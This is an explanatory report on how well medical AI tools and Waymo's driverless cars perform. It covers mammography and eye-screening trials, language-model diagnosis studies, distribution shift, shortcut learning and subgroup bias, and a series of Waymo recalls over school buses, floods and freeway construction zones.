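Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers at screening, a difference of 76 cancers. They raised only seven more false alarms, which is unusually few for that gain, since a test that finds more disease usually alarms more healthy people too.

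### Why finding more cancers is not proof of benefit

Some of the additional cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused harm and the women were treated needlessly. Nobody can tell from an individual scan or biopsy which ones these are. Finding a cancer earlier also does not help a woman whose treatment would have worked just as well later.

Interval cancers are a better guide because screening failed to catch them in time. They tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. If the additional cancers found in the AI group were dangerous and fast-growing, that group should later have had many fewer interval cancers.

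The AI-supported group had slightly fewer interval cancers, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 in the comparison group. RACGP, Australia's college of general practitioners, reported this as women being 12% less likely to receive a cancer diagnosis in the years after screening. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The trial was designed to test for non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening would lead to no more than 20% more interval cancers, and the result met that standard. Even an 18% increase would mean only about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

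The two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, because people were assigned to them at random. But when interval cancers are added to those found at screening, the AI group had about 420 and the other group about 355. A gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 50. So most of the additional cancers that radiologists found with AI would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without it. Some would have been found at the next screening or later, and others perhaps never.

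Hernström and colleagues offer evidence that many of the extra cancers mattered. The AI group had 53 more invasive cancers, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. It also had 23 more in situ cancers, meaning abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue and in some women never will. About half of these in situ cancers were of the highest grade, and the number of the lowest grade did not increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, says the results suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

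The panel may be right, but small cancers that have not spread would be expected with either earlier detection or overdiagnosis. In situ cancers also rose by 51%, about twice the increase in invasive ones. The next rounds of screening will help settle the question. If women in the other group were only diagnosed later, their total should catch up. If it never does, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation.

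The same doubt affects the trial's figures for sensitivity, which Gommers and colleagues put at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. If the two radiologists had found another 50 harmless cancers, their sensitivity would have risen from 74% (262 of 355) to 77% (312 of 405), though no woman would have benefited.

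A screening programme that is short of radiologists can use the software to cut its readings by almost half without a large rise in missed cancers. This justifies using the software even if finding the additional cancers turns out to bring little benefit.

### Germany and other programmes

The MASAI results come from four sites in one region of Sweden, with one brand of mammography machine, one version of one AI program and 16 radiologists, most of whom read over 5,000 examinations a year. Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a study of AI in Germany's screening programme. That programme had room to improve. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that it detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite using two readers.

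According to the European panel's paper, the number of cancers found rose by 18%, and the share of recalled women who had cancer rose by 20%. Both increases are in line with MASAI. But PRAIM did not assign women at random, so differences between the women, or between the radiologists who used AI and those who didn't, could explain part of the gain. PRAIM also leaves open the question of overdiagnosis.

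One program's results are a poor guide to another's. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, pooled the accuracy of programs working without a radiologist. It measured accuracy as the probability that a program rates a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.89, but the review estimated that accuracy in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. It recommends that each screening programme test the software on its own patients before using it.

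The review also concludes that the evidence does not support replacing the radiologist. MASAI cannot provide that evidence, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores. The trial did not test letting Transpara clear the lowest-scoring mammograms by itself.

### Why this field is favourable to trust

IDx-DR tests only for more than mild retinopathy, which is largely why researchers could measure its errors with only 900 people. But it can miss signs of other eye diseases. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the program gave six of them a negative result. It also gave a negative result to 13 of 26 patients with changes that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of sight loss. An eye doctor might have noticed these signs while checking for retinopathy.

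Somebody can also check the answer. Expert readers can grade the same eye, a biopsy can confirm a suspected tumour, and a cancer registry will eventually record most cancers screening missed. Checking is harder when a diagnosis depends on a patient's history and on symptoms she may describe differently to each doctor.

Finally, the procedure is fixed. Throughout the IDx-DR trial, the software stayed the same, every clinic used the same camera, and operators followed the same steps. When the German hospital left out the retakes and the eye drops, more than a third of its patients got no result. The staff could see most of these failures and send those patients to an ophthalmologist instead. A clinic can therefore rely on the trial's error rate only if it follows the trial's procedure, and it needs an ophthalmologist available for patients whose pictures the program cannot read.

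## How well do language models diagnose?

IDx-DR answers one question about four photographs. Diagnosing a patient with a fever and a headache is a much more open problem, because dozens of diseases could explain her symptoms. Her doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop looking. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt all of this in ordinary text, and researchers have begun to compare them with doctors.

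### Scoring an open question

Doctors usually begin with a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, with the most likely first. A language model writes its list in free text and can include any disease. Sensitivity and specificity are hard to apply to such a list because they require a fixed yes-or-no question. Researchers instead ask doctors to grade how close the list comes to the true diagnosis. On the commonly used Bond scale, a score of 5 means the list contains the exact diagnosis, and a 4 means it contains something very close.

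A model's measured accuracy depends on how many diagnoses it may list. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE on clinic patients. Its first suggestion was right or very close for 56% of them. The figure rises to 75% if its first three suggestions count, and to 90% if the first seven do. A company could truthfully advertise any of these numbers. With a longer list, a doctor may also have to order tests to rule out each extra disease, which these figures don't take into account.

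Language models also don't always give the same answer to the same question. They build a reply piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random. Developers can reduce this randomness, but small differences in how a question is worded can still change the advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues describe two people who sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). One reply advised lying down in a dark room, and the other advised seeking emergency care.

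### Published cases and emergency patients

The most detailed comparison with doctors is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026). The researchers tested OpenAI's o1 models, mostly an early version called o1-preview.

Researchers first tested o1-preview on 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal publishes these difficult real cases with their diagnoses, and researchers have used them to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78% of cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 52%. On 70 cases that an earlier study had used to test the older model GPT-4, o1-preview found the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 89%, compared with 73% for GPT-4. It also chose the right next test in 87.5% of the cases where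 choosing one made sense.

A model may do well on published cases because it read the answers during training. To check this, the researchers compared cases from before and after o1-preview's training data ended. The model found the diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But judging by these percentages, only about 34 cases were from the later period, so the comparison could easily have missed a real drop of ten points.

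One part of the study used the private records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, so memorisation is not a concern there. The o1 model, the older GPT-4o and two specialists in internal medicine each read the records as they stood at three points in a patient's care and listed up to five diagnoses each time. The table gives the share of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

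| Point in care | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the grading. Two other doctors read each patient's full record, including later visits, and agreed on the final diagnosis. Software then put all the lists into the same format, and the same two doctors graded them without being told who or what had written them. One grader could not tell the source of 84% of the lists, and the other could not tell for 94%. The first grader correctly identified the source of 15%, so nearly all of that grader's guesses seem to have been right. The blinding was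 therefore slightly imperfect, but this probably did not affect the results much.

The advantage of o1 was largest at triage, when there was least information. It found the diagnosis in more patients using only what the nurse had recorded than either doctor did after also reading the emergency doctor's notes. At admission, it led the better doctor by only two patients. It still missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 patients at triage, so a hospital could not have relied on its list of possible diagnoses to rule out other diseases.

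These results are limited evidence about emergency care. The hospital had admitted every patient in the sample, so the test cannot show how often o1 would miss a disease in someone the hospital sent home, or alarm a healthy person. The records also contained the treating doctors' observations and reasoning, so o1 was giving a second opinion. Neither o1 nor the two doctors it was compared with saw the patients, whose distress or colour might have helped an experienced doctor. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency staff mostly decide how urgently someone needs care and where to send them, which is a different task from naming the disease. Nobody acted on the lists, so the study cannot show whether using them would have helped patients.

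A separate test used teaching cases to examine "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those where a mistake is most dangerous. In a typical case, o1-preview listed 92% of them at triage, which was not significantly more than doctors or GPT-4 listed. The test had only 18 cases and could have missed a real advantage, but the model's superiority is still least certain for these diagnoses.

The largest gap between o1-preview and doctors was on five cases about what to do next for a patient. The model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary reference sources. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a published reply by allenlimd, argues that this gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. The objection has some force because a marking scheme that gives points for each correct item rewards long answers, and models tend to write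 longer answers than busy doctors. The emergency test is less open to this criticism because it limited everyone to five diagnoses.

### Early steps in the reasoning

Rao and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks*. In 2025 they gave 21 general-purpose models information about 29 standardised cases in stages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Medical students marked the answers against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. When given all the relevant information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers led the study. But every model failed on more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis.

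This does not necessarily contradict the Boston results, because the two studies count failures differently. According to 2 Minute Medicine, Rao and colleagues counted any answer that was not fully correct as a failure. A language model that names five of the six diseases in the answer key fails by this standard, but it would get full marks on the Bond scale if the patient's actual disease was among the five. The 80% failure rate therefore does not mean that the models missed the patient's disease in four out of five cases.

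The incomplete lists are still a concern, because doctors rarely test for a disease that nobody has thought of. The success rate of over 90% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because in a real clinic the relevant information isn't all provided at the start. Someone has to choose the questions and tests that produce it.

Newer models generally did better. Technology Networks reports overall scores from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for Grok 4 and GPT-5. Rao and colleagues did not test models that could look up guidelines or use medical calculators, and these tools might raise the scores. Mass General Brigham concluded that off-the-shelf models are "not ready for unsupervised clinical-grade deployment". That conclusion fits the results on the early steps, even if the failure rate overstates the danger.

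### Systems that gather the information themselves

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. One language model has the case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Another marks the final diagnosis, and the researchers add up what the tests and visits would have cost at American prices.

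Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful tests and one checks for mistakes.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
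| MAI-DxO with o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

OpenAI's o3 model was almost as accurate without the panel. The panel's main benefit was cutting the cost by more than two thirds.

The doctors' score of 20% is a poor measure of how well doctors diagnose in ordinary practice. They were generalists working on cases that a journal had chosen for their difficulty, and a family doctor would send many such patients to a specialist. The simulation made up realistic results for tests missing from the original case. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the simulated replies flagged only eight as possibly inappropriate, so the simulation seems carefully built. But real patients often give less clear and complete answers than a simulated case file does.

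In a test with real patients between April and November 2025, 100 adults typed their symptoms to AMIE before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic in Boston. AMIE took their history, choosing questions to fill in missing information, and suggested diagnoses they might discuss with their doctor. A doctor watched every conversation by video link and could stop it if there was a risk of harm.

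None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, but the supervising doctor spoke to patients three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. By the rule of three, no stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%, even among patients whom staff had already judged not to need emergency care.

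AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor. For 52 of the 98, the final diagnosis was a clinician's opinion that no test had confirmed. That is a weak standard for judging AMIE, and a partly circular one, because the clinic gave the doctors AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, and AMIE's list counted as correct if a doctor adopted one of them. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower but still high among the 46 patients with a confirming test, so circularity probably explains only a small part of the result.

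Graders who did not know whose work they were rating scored AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the doctors'. They rated its plans for further tests and treatment as safe as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. The doctors had more information, since they could examine the patient and read AMIE's conversation, while AMIE had only the chat.

The patients were also a selected group. The clinic had 1,452 urgent appointments in that period, and the study excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, did not speak English as their main language or could only take part by phone. Two people got past this screening because they gave one reason for the appointment but wanted to discuss another, a pregnancy-related problem in one case and a mental health problem in the other. A patient's real concern may emerge only during the conversation, so a diagnostic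 chatbot is harder to keep within its operating conditions than an eye-screening program.

### The trial in Kenya

The best evidence on patients' health comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow one if there is something to consider, and a red one if the patient may be at risk. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes every decision.

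*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared officers who had the AI tool with officers who did not, across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from some of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. This works out to diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and about 29% of visits with it. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI or Penda, and the reviewers could judge only what the officers wrote down.

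Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients recovered better when clinicians used AI Consult. Their trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 of their patients for 14 days. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

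Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). These raw figures slightly favour care without AI, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, for example, officers with AI saw 1,088 of the patients and officers without it saw 401. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

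Reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan in an officer's notes appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. In Michigan Public (2026), a clinician named Njeri says she would have sent a child home if the tool had not been checking her work. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

Better notes may not have led to better health for several reasons. Without the tool, only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure, so even perfect advice could have prevented only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, and a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in them. Some of the improvement may also have been in what officers recorded rather than what they did. The trial found no difference in how often they used antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

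Officers also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed fewer than 20% in full. The experts rated another 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. An officer can reject such an alert, but an autonomous system would act on it. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm caused by the tool, but note their trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

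The trial therefore supports using AI Consult as a second check, which costs about four cents in model use per patient. It offers much less support for letting the same model treat patients by itself, because no patient in the trial received care that way.

### When patients ask a chatbot

Many people already consult language models about their health without a clinician. Bean and colleagues cite surveys showing that one in six American adults asked a chatbot for health information at least once a month. The surveys date from May 2025 or earlier, so the share may well be higher now. In AMIE's trial, 24% of patients had already used a chatbot for their own health, though people who volunteer to talk to an AI system are probably keener on it than most.

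Bean and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people judge symptoms. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. The choices ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

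When researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time, but people using the same models named one less than 35% of the time. Participants without a chatbot had 76% higher odds of naming a relevant condition than those with one. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose where to seek care, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

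In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left important details out of their first message, and most of those 16 never supplied them. Partly as a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of conversations. When they did mention one, users often left it out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and users were not very good at identifying the correct ones.

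AMIE's results look far better, but the Boston researchers graded AMIE's own list, while Bean and colleagues graded what people concluded after the conversation. AMIE's 90% is therefore best compared with the models' own score of two thirds to three quarters, not the participants' 35%. Part of the remaining gap may arise because AMIE questions patients systematically instead of waiting for them to volunteer the right details. AMIE's patients were also describing symptoms they really had, which is probably easier than acting out a scenario.

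Even when tested without users, the models in the British study chose the right level of care only 56% of the time. For someone at home, this decision can matter more than the name of the disease. In 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product for consumers, and found that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, or with impending respiratory failure to get checked within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Bean and colleagues' participants also tended to underestimate urgency, whether or not they had a chatbot. But a company that offers health advice to the public should have to show that its product recognizes most emergencies, and ChatGPT Health did not do so in this test.

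### The evidence is older than the models

Apart from the test of ChatGPT Health, these studies used models from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the Kenyan trial and the British experiment both used GPT-4o, which is older. Patients and doctors now use models several generations newer. Such delays are hard to avoid. The Kenyan trial, for example, finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and appeared in print in June 2026.

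Newer models' error rates are probably lower than the published ones. o1-preview clearly beat GPT-4 on the same journal cases, and recent models did better in Rao and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o's failures are therefore too out of date to prove that current chatbots cannot diagnose.

The same goes for a company that cites the Kenyan trial as proof that its latest model is safe. A model that knows more medicine may not be more useful to patients. In the British experiment, Llama 3 working alone named a relevant condition in 99% of cases, compared with 91% for Command R+. But in conversations with users, Llama 3 mentioned one in only 67% of cases, compared with 73% for Command R+. Even AMIE's underlying model changed halfway through its trial, when the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. They expected the change to make little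 difference to AMIE's quality, but with about 50 patients on each model, they could not have detected a modest rise in errors.

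## Why can a system with a good average fail badly on some cases?

An error rate measures how often a system is wrong, but not which cases it gets wrong. Suppose two systems each make one error per 10,000 cases. The first makes its errors at random, while the second handles ordinary cases perfectly but gets 10% of a rare type wrong, and that type makes up 0.1% of all cases.

| | Errs at random | Errs on one rare kind of case |
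| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in a million cases | 100 | 100 |
| Risk in an ordinary case | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Risk in a rare case | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Errors left if the system declines every rare case | About 100 | None |
| Error rate if the rare kind grows to 5% of cases | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |

The second system is 1,000 times as dangerous as the first for people in the rare cases. Some people may be in such cases repeatedly, such as a child who crosses the same road to a school bus every morning. Over ten rare cases, the second system has a 65% chance of making at least one error, compared with 0.1% for the first.

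A system that fails only on a rare type of case is easier to repair than one that errs at random, because its errors have something in common and engineers may find a single cause. Until they do, they can avoid all its errors by not using it on those cases. If those cases are 0.1% of its work, it can still do the other 99.9%. Engineers can't do this with a system that errs at random, because they don't know in advance which cases to exclude.

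Ordinary testing can easily miss the problem. A random sample of 10,000 cases would contain only about ten of the rare kind, and the second system would make no errors on it more than a third of the time. Testing the system on 100 rare cases would produce about ten errors, but the testers would have to know which kind of case to collect.

### When the cases change

The last row of the table shows the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built and tested on and the cases it is now used on. The same system's error rate is 50 times as high because a kind of case it handles badly has become more common.

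A well-known example from medicine is a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, built the model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong and colleagues (2021) checked its scores against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019.

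Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 67% of these cases at the alert level the researchers tested. It would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher score to the one with sepsis 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Epic had reported 76% to 83% on the same measure.

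The drop may have come from differences between Michigan's patients and those at the hospitals where Epic developed the model, or from differences in how doctors treated and recorded sepsis. Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic. Michigan may have had fewer patients with sepsis too, but that alone cannot explain the drop, because the measure that fell doesn't depend on how common a disease is. Epic objected that the study had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That is a fair point about how to use the model, but it also means that a hospital could not rely on the published accuracy without checking the model on its own patients.

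### Shortcut learning

A system may also learn to rely on a cue that only happens to go with the right answer, which researchers call shortcut learning. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2020) describes an example involving pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube to drain the air around the lung. In a large public collection of chest X-rays, most images of a pneumothorax also showed a drain. A model trained on the collection ranked pneumothorax patients with a drain above patients with no pneumothorax 94% of the time, but did so only 77% of the time for pneumothorax patients without a drain. Those without a drain had not yet been treated, so they most needed the software to detect the problem.

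Shortcuts are hard to find because they work well in testing. If the test images come from the same collection as the training images, the drain is equally useful as a clue in both, and the overall score looks fine. The weakness appears only when someone scores the patients with drains separately from those without.

Epic's sepsis model may have used a similar clue. Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested the original version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when it used data from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time when it used data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test when sepsis is suspected. Much of its apparent accuracy therefore came from signs that doctors were already worried, and an alert at that stage adds little.

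Epic revised the model in 2022, changing the information it uses and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients. Local training reduces the distribution shift between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that the model will work well at another.

### Groups that are rare in the data

Developers usually train a model to make as few errors as possible in total, which favours large groups over small ones. Suppose 95,000 training images come from one group of patients and 5,000 from another. Lowering the error rate by one percentage point in the large group prevents 950 errors, while lowering it by ten points in the small group prevents only 500. If the model cannot do both, training will tend to favour the large group, even though each patient in the small group would benefit much more.

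Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) looked for such gaps in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained models on large public collections of X-rays and counted how often the models labelled a sick patient as having no finding. This happened more often to women, Black patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. The error rate could be even higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups. As with IDx-DR's negative results, such a mistake may go unnoticed.

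Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that flaws in the data could produce some of the gap. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and if it made more mistakes for some groups, the models would appear to perform worse for those groups than they actually did. This makes the measured gap less reliable, but the models may still have been unfair. A hospital could find out whether a particular product is fair by having experts grade a sample of images from each group.

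Removing a gap between patient groups at one hospital may not remove it at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that corrections that worked on the original data often failed on patients from elsewhere. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested research models of their time, so their figures do not apply to products on sale now. But a buyer still needs separate results for each large group of patients, from hospitals like its own.

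### One fault in thousands of cars

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. Suppose 1,000 of them each meet a stopped school bus, and each has a 1% chance of driving past it illegally. On average ten will do so, and the number will nearly always be between 2 and 20. Now suppose 1,000 driverless cars run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that the latest release has a fault that makes every car pass the bus. The average is also ten, but there is a 99% chance that no car passes the bus and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

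Real faults are rarely this uniform, and human errors are not completely independent either. In the January 2026 incident in Austin, for example, another driver followed the Waymo car past the bus. But a thousand trips past the same roadworks by cars with the same software are much more like one test repeated than a thousand separate tests. A fleet's long record may therefore be weaker evidence about an unusual situation than its mileage makes it seem.

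In medicine also, a screening program that misses a patient because of something unusual about her retina may miss her again next year, and the same program at another clinic may miss her too. Two doctors would be less likely to make the same mistake.

Shared software also lets a repair reach every car. Waymo updated all 3,067 systems affected by its school bus fault in less than two weeks, and no government could retrain every motorist that quickly. But an update can spread a new fault to the whole fleet, which is how the school bus problem began.

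### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to where students were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an inquiry on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving so many miles, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

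The fault came from an interaction between two parts of the software. One was the August 2025 change to how the cars predicted what others would do. The other, Waymo told NHTSA, was an older feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles and had not caused the problem before. An engineer checking either part alone might have found nothing wrong.

Waymo's monitoring detected its first known case on the same day as the Atlanta incident, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past it. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to issue a fix before its next scheduled release, and every affected car had it by 17 November.

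Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district disagreed and reported five more incidents in November. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet. But the district had counted 20 citations by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), and Waymo announced a formal recall that month. The NTSB lists two more incidents in January 2026, including the one in which a remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

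These failures were a small share of all encounters with school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars safely handled thousands of these encounters every week, according to Education Week (2026). If there were 2,000 a week, the 12 citations in the recall report would amount to about one for every 1,200 encounters over those seven weeks. The true rate was probably higher, because some buses may not have cameras to record violations, as the Austin bus in the NTSB's report did.

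In November 2026, NHTSA opened its inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Reuters reported that Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Few school buses run during the summer holidays, but that period also includes the spring and the start of a new school year. If the claim is true, the original repair was inadequate and later ones were much better.

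### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Waymo told NHTSA that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood washed the car off the road, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. It also recalled 3,791 systems while it worked on a permanent repair. These restrictions did not change how the cars responded to deep water, so they could protect the cars only if Waymo predicted where the water would be.

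In May, two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. The company then suspended its service in Dallas and five other cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to the Dallas Observer. It had believed it could fix the software without interrupting service. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem, Texas Public Radio reported.

### Freeway construction zones

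Waymo began offering freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix. Five more cars did so on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

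Passenger Elliot Slade described a ride that month in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. His car sped up in a construction zone with police behind it, and he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. The car eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential area.

Waymo decided on a recall in June. It told NHTSA that the cars had failed to recognise construction zones, or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. New software was meant to correct both faults and slow the car whenever it might be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

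The repair did not stop incidents in closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it. Waymo restricted its freeway driving that day, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

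On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said the incidents had continued after Waymo's earlier corrective actions. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

Waymo stressed that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries and called them "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept when seven cars made the same mistake in one day. On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. It described the recalls as "standard steps", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on the closed-lane repair, and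 its cars remained off the freeways.

The other recall followed a collision in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car recognised the officer's signal and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and when they had gone, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its software for this fault on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

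In several of these incidents, the car had detected what mattered. It stopped for the bus, noticed the water or obeyed the officer, but then did the wrong thing. The fault lay in how the software weighed competing goals or in what it kept track of, so better cameras alone would not have prevented it. Such faults are also hard to test for, because a car can pass a test of recognising floods and still drive into one.

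### Few injuries and repeated violations

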